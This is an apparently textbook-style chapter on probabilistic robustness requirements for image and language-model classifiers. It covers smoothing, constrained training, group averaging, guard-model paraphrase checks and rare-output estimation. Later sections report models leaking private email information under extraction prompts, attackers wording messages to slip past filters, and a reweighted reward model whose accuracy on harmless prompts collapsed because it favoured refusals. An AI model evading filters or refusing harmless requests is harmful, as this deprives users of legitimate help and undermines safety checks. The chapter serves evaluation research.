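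The argument doesn't apply to an arbitrary list of mutations. It works because many of the same images can arise from adding noise to either $x$ or $x'$. With a list of 20 mutations, the altered versions of $x$ and those of a slightly different photo $x'$ are usually 40 different images. A classifier can be right on the first 20 and wrong on the other 20, so the average for $x$ implies nothing about $x'$. The guarantee also doesn't cover the mutations themselves. Raising every pixel value by 2 out of 255 moves a 224 × 224 photo by 3.0, more than seven times the guaranteed distance of 0.395, and snow moves it much further.

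Changes that add up the way noise does are exceptions. If the mutation adds a normally distributed amount to the brightness of the whole photo, and no pixel reaches the end of its range, the same four steps work with brightness in place of distance. With an average predicted probability of 0.943 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the brightness change, the averaged classifier keeps its label for every brightness change up to 0.158, or 40 levels out of 255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have also changed the shape of the noise to protect regions other than a ball, and that others have proved limits on what smoothing can achieve.

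### The arguments for each requirement

Robey and colleagues make the fullest case against the worst-case requirement. They argue that a few rare changes cause most of the loss in accuracy, and that training against them makes the classifier worse on everything else. They also prove that, for two overlapping groups of points with a straight boundary between them, the loss in accuracy from probabilistic robustness with any tolerance above zero shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the loss from worst-case robustness does not shrink.

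Probabilistic robustness to pixel noise reduces accuracy only a little because it is a much weaker requirement than worst-case robustness. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of a random change is in directions that don't move the image towards the decision boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random change of a given length typically moves it only about 1/55 of that length towards the boundary. For the classifier to be right on 99% of random changes, the image has to be about 4% of the full length away from a straight boundary. To withstand an attacker, it has to be the full length away, 24 times as far. This difference doesn't arise for snow or darkness, because the change is equally large whether the weather or an attacker produces it.

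The accuracy lost by requiring worst-case robustness also depends on the set of changes. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, adversarial training on pixel changes reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 10 points. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about one point on CIFAR-10 and not at all on ImageNet. Much of the evidence that worst-case robustness is too conservative therefore concerns pixel changes within a norm ball, rather than worst-case requirements in general.

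Worst-of-ten training took about six times as long as standard training, and Engstrom and colleagues estimate that searching the full grid during training would multiply the time by 100 to 1,000. Checking the minimum predicted probability over a short list of changes after training requires no extra model runs, because the runs used to compute the average also give the minimum.

In favour of worst-case robustness, Cohen and colleagues point to defences that seemed to work until someone attacked them more skilfully. The CIFAR-10 network with 0.7% accuracy under attack shows that an average over random changes does not reveal this weakness. Engstrom and colleagues extend the argument to settings without an attacker, reasoning that if ten random rotations are enough to find an error on most images, errors will occur in ordinary use too. Their finding supports a stricter requirement on rotations,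 but a higher floor on the average or a tail average might be strict enough.

Rice and colleagues favor something between the worst case and the average, and say most people probably want the same. They say critics find the worst case too focused on extremes and the average not robust enough. They add that the worst case isn't meaningful for normally distributed noise, because the noise has no largest value.

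### Choosing a requirement

The choice depends mainly on who or what causes the input change. If the weather, the camera or the road causes it, and errors are as easy to correct as the mapping company's, a bound on the average is enough. If one condition could cause a run of failures, the specification can set a floor on the tail average instead of a separate floor for that condition. If a single failure on any listed change is unacceptable, the requirement should apply to the minimum over the list.

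If an attacker chooses the change, the minimum has to be taken over everything the attacker could do, which is usually more than the developer has listed. A norm ball is suitable only when the attacker can alter individual pixels, for example in an uploaded file. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't alter individual pixels, but can make a large change to a small area.

Often both apply, because an attacker chooses the sticker but not the weather. One of the attacks that Dreossi and colleagues describe has this structure: the attacker looks for an altered image that keeps its wrong label on average over many rotations, shifts and viewpoints. The matching requirement takes the minimum over the attacker's options and the average over the rest:

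$$\min_{s \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[p(y \mid m(s(x)))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is the set of stickers, including no sticker, and $M$ is the usual mutation set. Suppose the average probability of "stop" over $M$ is 0.943 without a sticker and 0.92, 0.91 and 0.60 with three different stickers. The classifier fails a required minimum of 0.90 because an attacker would choose the third sticker. Averaging over the stickers as well would give 0.843, which is too low for the ordinary sign and too high for the sign under attack.

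## Training a classifier to meet the requirement

A developer whose classifier fails the check can retrain it with different images or a different objective, or change how the trained classifier makes predictions.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a classifier on mutated copies of its training images and gives each copy the original's label. At each step, the training program draws a random mutation for each image and adjusts the network to reduce the log loss on the result. Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, write the objective for $N$ training images as an average over images and mutations. With log loss, it is

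$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[-\ln p(y_i \mid m(x_i))\big]$$

If the program draws mutations according to their weights, this is the dataset-wide version of the requirement, with log loss in place of predicted probability.

Lowering the average log loss also guarantees a minimum average probability. Write $\ell$ for the log loss on a mutated image, so that $p = e^{-\ell}$. The function $e^{-t}$ is convex, which means that its curve bends upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. If the mean log loss is at most $L$, then

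$$\mathbb{E}[p] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell}\big] \ge e^{-\mathbb{E}[\ell]} \ge e^{-L}$$

A mean log loss of 0.105 or less therefore guarantees a floor of 0.90, because $-\ln 0.90$ is 0.105.

The converse is false, because a classifier can meet the floor and still have a very high mean log loss. A single confident error can dominate the mean log loss while barely changing the average probability. In the stop-sign example, the mean log loss of 0.159 guarantees an average probability of at least $e^{-0.159}$ = 0.853, but the true average is 0.943.

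Developers don't train directly on the average probability because a network learns from the slope of its objective, and the average probability is almost flat where the network is most wrong. When the correct label has probability $p$, a small increase in its score reduces the log loss at a rate of $1 - p$ but raises the probability at a rate of only $p(1 - p)$. At $p = 0.0001$, these rates are 0.9999 and about 0.0001, so training on the average probability would hardly correct a confident error.

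Data augmentation sets no target for the average predicted probability, so the average may end up above or below the floor. It also doesn't ensure that the network treats mutated versions of an image alike. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues point out in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) that augmentation minimises an average loss, and that the resulting network need not be even approximately invariant.

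### Constraints and fixed penalties

One way to give mutated images more influence is to use a penalty, which adds their loss, multiplied by a fixed coefficient $c$, to the ordinary loss. With a constraint, the training program must instead minimise the ordinary loss while keeping the loss on mutated images at or below a stated limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty is unsuitable for enforcing a non-negotiable requirement. The penalty's coefficient sets the weight of one loss relative to another, and the developer learns what level of the penalized loss it produces only after a full training run. Lowering the coefficient also weakens the requirement while looking like routine tuning, whereas a change to an explicit limit is obvious.

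For some problems, no coefficient $c$ gives the right answer. Suppose we want to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with $\sin x$ at most 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$. But when $c$ is below one, $\cos x + c \sin x$ is lowest at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. When $c$ is above one, it is lowest at 0, where $\sin x$ is further below the limit than it needs to be.

Ramirez and colleagues also tested a requirement similar to a mutation-based specification. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried a penalty coefficient of zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a method that adjusts the coefficient during training.

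| Method | Average probability of class 0 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, $c$ = 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Fixed penalty, $c$ = 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Fixed penalty, $c$ = 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% |
| Adjusted coefficient | 70.0% | 84.3% |

No fixed coefficient came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable coefficient. Their requirement also conflicts with the labels, since only half the points belong to class 0. Requiring a minimum average probability for the correct label mostly rewards the same thing as the ordinary loss, so a fixed penalty may do less harm in that case. The developer would still have to train repeatedly to find the coefficient.

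### Primal-dual training

The method with an adjusted coefficient is called primal-dual training, and the coefficient is called a multiplier. Hounie and colleagues use it to train image classifiers under an invariance constraint. They start with the multiplier $\gamma$ at zero and repeat four steps for each batch of images:

1. Draw a mutation for each image, favouring mutations with a high loss.
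2. Compute $\ell$, the average loss on the unchanged images, and $s$, the average loss on the mutated images minus the limit.
3. Adjust the network to reduce $\ell + \gamma s$.
4. Add $\eta s$ to $\gamma$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and reset $\gamma$ to zero if it has become negative.

While the network violates the constraint, $s$ is positive and the multiplier $\gamma$ rises, which gives the mutated images more weight. When the loss on mutated images is below the limit, $\gamma$ falls. Suppose the limit is 0.105, the loss on mutated images stays at 0.159 and $\eta$ is 0.01. After 1,000 batches, $\gamma$ is 0.54, and the mutated images have 0.54/1.54 = 35% of the total weight.

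For step 1, Hounie and colleagues use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler. It draws one mutation at random, proposes another, and switches with a probability equal to the new loss divided by the old one, or always if the new loss is higher. After many proposals, it selects each mutation with a probability proportional to its loss. In the running example, it would then select snow 94% of the time. With only two proposals, as in their main experiments, it would select snow about 14% of the time, compared with 5% under equal weights. Their constraint is therefore stricter than a limit on the plain average, and more like the tail-average training of Robey and colleagues. To train for a mutation-based specification, a developer would draw mutations in proportion to their weights rather than their losses.

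Hounie and colleagues compared their method with TrivialAugment, which applies one random change to each training image. Both methods used the same wide ranges of changes, including rotations of up to 135 degrees.

| Images | Network | TrivialAugment | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40-2 | 96.32% | 97.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.46% | 97.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-40-2 | 79.86% | 81.19% |
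| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.33% | 84.89% |
| House numbers | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.11% | 98.01% |

These accuracies were measured on the ordinary test images, so they show that the constraint needn't harm normal performance, but not how well the networks handle mutated test images. Constrained training did slightly worse on house numbers with the wide ranges than with narrower ones (98.15%), possibly because a large rotation can make a 6 look like a 9, so the mutations no longer preserve the label.

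The limits in these experiments were also looser than a typical specification would need. They ranged from 0.2 for house numbers to 1.2 for one of the CIFAR-100 networks, which by Jensen's inequality guarantee average probabilities of only 0.82 and 0.30. Hounie and colleagues chose these limits to maximise accuracy. For most limits, the multiplier rose until the network met the constraint and then fell, but for the strictest limits it had not settled after 200 passes through the training data.

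The theory behind the method doesn't guarantee that the final network meets the constraint, even on the training images, so the developer still has to check the finished classifier on new photos. Ramirez and colleagues add that the multiplier can oscillate, in which case the developer has to damp its updates.

### Averaging at prediction time

A developer can also average the network's predictions without changing the network. The averaged classifier runs the network on every mutated version of an input photo and returns the mean probability for each label. For the base photo of the stop sign, it gives "stop" a probability of 0.943.

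In use, however, the classifier may receive a photo that is already mutated, which it then mutates again. With 20 arbitrary mutations, this can produce 400 twice-mutated photos, such as a snowy photo with more snow. Results on the 20 photos mutated once guarantee nothing about these 400.

The problem disappears if the mutations form a group. A set of mutations is a group if it includes leaving the photo unchanged, applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying one mutation in the set, and a mutation in the set can undo each one. The images that a group can produce from one photo form that photo's orbit. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes an invariant function as one that is constant on each orbit.

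Let $\bar p$ be the averaged classifier for a group of $n$ equally weighted mutations. If $h$ is any mutation in the group, then

$$\bar p(y \mid h(x)) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m \in M} p(y \mid m(h(x))) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m' \in M} p(y \mid m'(x)) = \bar p(y \mid x)$$

The middle step holds because following $h$ with each mutation in the group produces every member of the group exactly once. The averaged classifier therefore has the same output on every mutated version of $x$, so its average and minimum are equal.

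Suppose a recycling plant photographs old road signs from above, and a stop sign can lie in any of four orientations, 90 degrees apart. The network's "stop" probabilities for the four orientations are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05. The averaged classifier turns each photo through all four orientations and averages the network's outputs, which gives (3 × 0.99 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.755. If the photo arrives already turned by 90 degrees, the network receives the same four images in a different order, so the average is still 0.755. The averaged classifier therefore labels all four photos correctly, including the one that the original network mislabels.

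Averaging moved probability from the three easy photos to the difficult one and left the expected predictive probability unchanged at 0.755. Averaging over an equally weighted group can therefore make a failing classifier meet a worst-case requirement, but never a mutation-based requirement over the same group.

The averaged classifier must weight all four orientations equally. If it gave 70% of the weight to the photo as received and 10% to each of the other three orientations, it would assign "stop" a probability of 0.896 on an easy photo and only 0.332 on the difficult one.

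Exact averaging requires four runs of the network per photo instead of one, or eight if the group also includes mirror images. Lyle and colleagues note that the computation grows in proportion to the size of the group. For an infinite group, the developer has to average over a sample of the changes, so the answers match only approximately.

Few mutation lists form a group. Blur and snow can't be undone, and two rotations of up to 5 degrees can add up to 10, which is outside the list. Averaging over other lists can still help, but it doesn't give this guarantee. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, trained ordinary networks on three image collections with random crops and flips. Averaging over ten altered copies of each test image gave better results than using the image alone.

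### Bayesian training with mutations

Computing a Bayesian network's posterior requires a likelihood, the probability that a given parameter setting $\theta$ assigns to the observed labels. Mutated images are hard to include correctly in the likelihood, because counting 20 mutated copies of a photo as 20 training examples amounts to counting one person's label as 20 independent judgements, which makes the posterior overconfident.

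Nabarro and colleagues explain that the average log loss doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't correspond to a probability distribution over labels. Suppose there are two labels and two mutations, and the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 on one mutation and 0.05 on the other. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives 0.222 for "stop" and 0.097 for the other label, which add up to 0.32 instead of one. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.52 and 0.48, which add up to one.

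Nabarro and colleagues therefore place the average inside the logarithm. For one training image, the log-likelihood is

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[p(y \mid m(x), \theta)\big]$$

This is the logarithm of the expected predictive probability, so the posterior favours networks with a high average probability on the training photos. With a fixed, short list of mutations, the developer can compute it exactly. With a continuous range, the developer can estimate it by averaging the probabilities over $K$ random mutations and taking the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, this estimate is on average no higher than the true value, and its expected value gets closer to the true value as $K$ grows. Ordinary augmentation is the crudest case, $K$ = 1. In tests on CIFAR-10, two samples were clearly better than one, but using more than eight brought little benefit.

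The main purpose of their study was to explain the cold posterior effect, in which Bayesian networks predict better after researchers concentrate the posterior on its most probable settings. Some researchers suspected that data augmentation caused the effect by making the likelihoods invalid. The effect persisted with corrected likelihoods in all but one variant, which performed poorly. Concentrating the posterior changes the average over networks, so a developer who does this to get better predictions needs to check the floor with the networks that the system will use.

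### Choosing data to move a posterior average

The corrected likelihood rewards a high average but doesn't set a floor. For a Bayesian network, the floor is a condition on the posterior expectation of a single quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}[\phi(\theta)] \ge 1 - \varepsilon, \qquad \phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[p(y \mid m(x), \theta)\big]$$

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose a way to choose training data that move such an expectation by a desired amount. They first estimate its susceptibility to each training example, which is how fast the expectation changes as the example gets more weight. Up to a constant, the susceptibility to example $j$ is

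$$\chi_j = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - \bar\ell\,\big]$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that example, $\bar\ell$ is the average loss, and the covariance is over networks drawn from the posterior near the trained one. If networks that do well on example $j$ also tend to have a high $\phi$, then giving the example more weight raises the expectation.

The second step finds the smallest change in the weights that produces the desired shift. When only one quantity has to shift, each weight changes in proportion to its susceptibility. Suppose the training data contain equal groups of snowy, night and clear photos, with susceptibilities of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, and the average has to rise by 0.03. The squared susceptibilities sum to 0.26, so the developer multiplies each susceptibility by 0.03/0.26. The weight of the snowy photos rises by 4.6%, and the weights of the night and clear photos fall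 by 1.2% and 3.5%.

Wang and Murfet did not test this on any robustness requirement, mutation-based or otherwise. They mention robustness in an appendix as an example of a possible target, and describe such applications as prospective. In one experiment, they sped up or suppressed a mechanism for copying repeated text in a language model with 3 million parameters. In the other, small networks learned to check whether brackets match, and could do so by a correct rule or by merely counting brackets. When Wang and Murfet added examples they expected to favour counting, all 100 retrained networks learned to count. Examples chosen to favour the correct rule raised average accuracy from 31% to 50% on the test that separates the two rules, but measurements showed that the examples did so in a different way than predicted.

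The closest published case is a follow-up from September 2026, *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet worked with a 9-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model is meant to give better answers to a prompt higher scores, but such models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench presents each good and bad answer in three styles, from short to long and formatted. Changing the style resembles a label-preserving mutation, because the good answer is still the better one.

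The researchers aimed to lower the average loss on pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and to raise it on pairs in which the better answer does. After they retrained the model on reweighted data, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the first kind of pair and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the second. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The method therefore moved averages in the intended directions at a realistic scale, but the researchers set no floor, and a floor would not require raising the loss on the second kind of pair.

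As a serious side effect, accuracy on harmless prompts that a model should answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the better answer had the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. Resetting the weights of these pairs to normal recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, so for most classifiers, adding a constraint to ordinary training would take much less computation.

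### Training to the list

All these methods can improve the score without making the classifier more useful. A network that gives "stop" a probability of 0.94 on 19 photos and 0.05 on the snowy one averages 0.896 and fails. If training raises the 19 probabilities to 0.95, the average becomes 0.905 and the network passes, though it still doesn't recognize the snowy sign.

Inflated confidence can have the same effect. Doubling every score in the earlier three-label example raises the probability of "stop" from 0.947 to 0.997 without changing any label. The developer should therefore report accuracy and calibration on mutated photos alongside the average predicted probability.

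A network may also learn to handle the listed mutations only on images like those in the training set. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) warns that networks trained with augmentation tend to memorise invariances on the training distribution, whereas an invariance built into the network holds for any data. To detect memorisation, the developer needs to test the network on new photos as well as on mutations absent from training. The following averages are invented.

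| | Mutations used in training | Held-out mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| New photos | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Here the classifier loses 0.03 on new photos but 0.10 on new mutations, so widening the mutation set would probably help more than collecting more photos of the same kind.

The held-out mutations should differ in kind from the training ones, since a network trained on rotations of 4 and 6 degrees will probably also handle 5. But if the van drives through snow, it would be unwise to leave snow out of training permanently. The developer can instead leave out one kind of mutation at a time, train on the rest and test on the missing kind, then train the final classifier on all of them. This requires one extra training run per kind.

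Held-out results lose their value once the developer uses them to make choices. Wang and colleagues checked their reward models on a second benchmark, but they had also consulted it when choosing their targets, so they call it a validation set rather than a true held-out test.

### When the constraint cannot be met

Ramirez and colleagues point out that in primal-dual training, a multiplier that keeps growing often means the network can't satisfy the constraint. Several constraints may also be impossible to meet together. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that it is hard to know in advance which limits to relax, because the effect depends on the model, the data and the learning algorithm.

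Resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and other researchers introduced in 2023, finds the relaxation during training. It adds an allowance $u_i$ to each limit and charges a cost for it. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) works this out for a total cost of $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i u_i^2$, where $\beta$ sets how expensive it is to relax a limit. The best allowance is then

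$$u_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\beta}$$

so the limits that are hardest to meet, which have the largest multipliers, get the most relief. Suppose snow, darkness and blur each have a log-loss limit of 0.105, $\beta$ is 20, and the multipliers settle at 4, 0.5 and 0. The limits become 0.305, 0.130 and 0.105, which guarantee average probabilities of 0.74, 0.88 and 0.90.

A classifier that meets the relaxed limits hasn't met the original specification. The allowances show the developer which photos to check first, in this case the snowy ones. If people can't read the signs in those photos either, the floor for "stop" should never have applied to them, and the developer should correct the mutation set and issue a new version. If people can read them, the developer can collect more snowy photos or train a larger network. If that fails, the remaining choices are to openly approve a lower floor, with its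 higher rate of missed signs, or to keep the van off the road when it snows.

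## Applying the requirement to language models

A developer can use a language model as a classifier by asking it to choose from a fixed list of labels, for instance to judge whether a message is harmful or a piece of code is faulty. The requirement's formula stays the same, but the probability of a label is harder to define, and no simple arithmetic can reword a message the way a matrix can rotate a photo.

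### Getting a label probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a prompt shows the model a threatening message and asks it to answer "yes" if the message is harmful and "no" if it isn't. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, "Yes" 0.25, "no" 0.05, and all other tokens together 0.10. The two spellings of "yes" add up to 0.85, or 0.944 if the developer rescales the probabilities of the two labels to add up to one. With a floor of 0.90, the model passes only if the probabilities are rescaled. The specification therefore has to list the tokens that count for each label and state how to treat all other tokens. If the system treats any other answer as an error, 0.85 is the right figure.

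If a service doesn't provide token probabilities, the developer can ask the same question many times at the finished system's temperature setting and count the answers. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so each paraphrase scores zero or one and the average is the share of paraphrases classified correctly. At higher temperatures, each sample can combine a new random paraphrase with one new answer to it, as with random networks in the Bayesian case, so the earlier sample sizes still apply.

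Some labels describe a whole answer, such as whether it contains dangerous information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures for this: the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the probability of a key word within that sentence, and the share of sampled answers that contain the key word. The first takes only one run of the model but leaves out every other sentence with the same content. The third is closest to what a developer wants to know but takes the most computation.

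If the model reasons before it answers, the label probability is an average over the reasoning it might produce. Writing $r$ for the text of the reasoning,

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[p(y \mid x, r)\big]$$

Suppose that eight out of ten chains of reasoning lead a model to give "harmful" a probability of 0.99, and the other two lead it to give 0.02. The label probability is 0.796, but a developer who reads the token probability after a single chain will see either 0.99 or 0.02. Reading the token probability before any reasoning measures a different classifier, one that answers without reasoning. The developer can estimate the label probability by sampling many complete answers and counting how often the label is "harmful", or by averaging the token probability over many chains.

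*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same split between reasoning and answer for reasoning models, but tests only models that answer directly. *BEAVER* (2025) uses this split to check whether models' answers follow their reasoning. It samples the reasoning, then computes proven bounds on the probability of the answer given that reasoning.

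### Mutations of text and code

Common mutations range from a single letter to a whole text, and each can change the correct label in its own way.

| Mutation | Change | How the label can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | One letter changes | "now" becomes "not" |
| Synonym | A similar word replaces another | The new word doesn't fit the context |
| Paraphrase | The whole sentence changes | A threat becomes a joke |
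| Translation | The text goes into another language and back | A negation or a tone disappears |
| Reordered options | The labels appear in a new order | The correct option now has a different letter |
| Renamed variables | Names in the code change | A new name clashes with an existing one |

*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) reviews earlier studies that applied many of these mutations to descriptions of programming tasks, including translating them into French or German and back. One study also changed terms such as "ascending order" to "descending order". This changes which program is correct, so it tests for excessive invariance, as does editing a 50 sign to read 80.

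Reorderings of answer options are among the few text mutations that form a group. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a classifier that averages its predictions over all 24 gives the same answer whichever order it receives.

Random rewording can also shift a model's outputs consistently in one direction, as well as scattering them. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) found such a shift under prompt changes that preserve meaning. Correcting for it recovered a substantial part of the lost performance without retraining the model.

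### Checking that the meaning survives

For code, the developer can run the original and the mutated program on the same tests to check whether the mutation changed the program's behavior. Text has no such tests, so developers often ask another language model whether the meaning changed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this for guard models, which are classifiers that estimate the probability that a response is safe. It discards paraphrases that the other model judges to have changed the meaning, and the guard model should then give the original and all the remaining paraphrases the same label. This is a worst-case requirement, but a developer could instead average the same probabilities and compare the average with a floor.

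The judging model sometimes accepts paraphrases that are no longer harmful and rejects ones that still are. Suppose a model writes 1,000 paraphrases of a harmful message, and 50 of them are no longer harmful. If the judge rejects 40 of these 50 and also 95 of the 950 that are still harmful, the final list has 855 harmful paraphrases and 10 harmless ones. Since every probability lies between zero and one, the 10 harmless ones can change the average predicted probability by at most 10/865, or about 0.012.

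Wrongly rejected paraphrases can cause a larger error. If the classifier averages 0.943 on the 855 correctly accepted paraphrases but gives "harmful" a probability of zero on the 95 wrongly rejected ones, its average over all 950 is only 0.849. This is a risk when the judge and the classifier are similar models, because wording that causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the other. People should therefore check a sample of the rejected paraphrases as well as the accepted ones.

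### How small a change breaks generated code

Ghosh Paul and colleagues, in the November 2026 version of their paper, measure how far the description of a programming task can change before a language model writes a program that behaves differently. They call the changed descriptions mutants and test them in order of distance:

1. Replace up to five words in the description, each with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of numerical word meanings based on which words occur together.
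2. Compute each mutant's distance from the original description and sort the mutants.
3. Ask the model for a program for the original description, then for each mutant, nearest first.
4. Compare the programs' behaviour on automatically generated tests.
5. Stop at the first mutant whose program behaves differently, and record its distance and that of the last success before it.

Because a sentence can't change by half a word, the two distances can differ. They would be equal for a rotation, which can vary by any amount.

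They tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, all old models by the time of this version, on 900 Java tasks with ten measures of distance. On average, a model first failed after two or three words were replaced, each with roughly its second- or third-nearest word. By one measure, the average distance to the first failure was 0.53 for Gemini Pro, 0.51 for Codex, 0.41 for Falcon and 0.40 for Llama 2. The ranking is less certain than these figures suggest, because Gemini Pro differed from all three other models by a statistically significant amount on only one of the ten measures. Models failed sooner on more complex tasks, and sooner on topics such as multi-threading than on simple array or string problems.

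The figure of two or three words depends on how the mutants are sorted. When Ghosh Paul and colleagues sorted them by number of word edits, the first failure came after an average of 1.1 to 1.4 changed words, so a single replacement was enough for most tasks.

The distance to the first failure depends on a single bad mutant, so it is closer to a worst-case measure than to an average. The number of queries gives a rough idea of the average. Each task took 14 or 15 queries, including the original, and ended with one failure, so 7% to 8% of the tested mutants failed. The tested mutants were mainly those closest to the original.

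Some of the failures may be reasonable. One mutant asks for a program to "replace a specified protagonist while another character", which no programmer could be expected to understand. Ghosh Paul and colleagues deliberately allow such errors because users make them too, and acknowledge that the validity of the mutants can only be checked informally. A specification with a floor would have to exclude mutants like this one.

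### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

To make a statistical claim about prompts in general, a developer needs to specify precisely how to sample them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. A Lumos program represents possible scenarios as a graph, samples a random part of the graph and turns that part into a prompt, with an image if needed. The program then counts the model's acceptable responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for the proportion of responses that are acceptable.

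In one specification, the vision-language model Qwen-VL advised a self-driving car turning right in the rain. Its responses were incorrect and unsafe with a probability of at least 90%. In another, Chaudhary and colleagues showed with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it.

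*BEAVER* also gives guarantees over a distribution, but it proves limits on the probability of a bad output for each prompt instead of sampling answers. Sampling error therefore comes only from the choice of prompts, as in the share-of-inputs version of the requirement. With 300 random prompts per task and 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial privacy prompts were risky for each of five models. For toxic language, the lower limits on the share of risky prompts ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for the worst model. At 99% confidence, the limits were only one or two percentage points lower.

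A few hundred prompts can show that a model fails often, but are far too few to show that it almost never fails. If a model has no failures on 300 random prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure.

Even then, the guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which bounds the error rate of models that judge other models' outputs, requires the generating model, its settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts to stay fixed. If a change to any of these alters the distribution, the developer has to compute the guarantee again. People who want to get a message past a filter choose their wording for that purpose, so a guarantee for random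 prompts doesn't limit how often they succeed.

### One failure in a million

Suppose a message filter fails on one message in a million and handles ten million messages. The expected number of failures is ten. If failures are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-10} = 0.99995$$

and the number of failures will be between 4 and 17 with a probability of 97.5%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the same failure rate means 2,500 failures a day.

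Failures can also cluster. If a million users each send the same message ten times, and the filter either always or never fails on a given message, the expected number of failures is still ten. But on average they come from about one user, and the chance of at least one failure drops to 63%.

Missing ten insults may be tolerable, but giving ten answers that help someone build a weapon is not. A floor of 0.90 on the average probability is far too weak for preventing such answers, because it allows up to two million failures in ten million uses.

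Measuring a failure rate of one in a million is difficult even with unlimited computing power, because a judge has to recognise the failures. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, ten million answers produce about 10,000 false alarms and only ten real failures. The developer would have to review the flagged answers by hand or use a far more accurate judge.

### Estimating rare outputs

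Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether probabilities this small can be estimated without billions of runs. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens. For each pairing of model and input type, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probability that it ranks each token first. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

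Two of the methods use importance sampling, the same reweighting as in the earlier snow example, to draw more of the inputs likely to produce the token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, takes the numbers the model computes for each input just before its output and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It then recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 inputs would yield 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This assumes that the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Importance sampling did best overall, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition, while a simple bell-curve fit was barely better than always giving the same answer.

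The ranking depends partly on how errors are scored. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so every method's estimates were first adjusted using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

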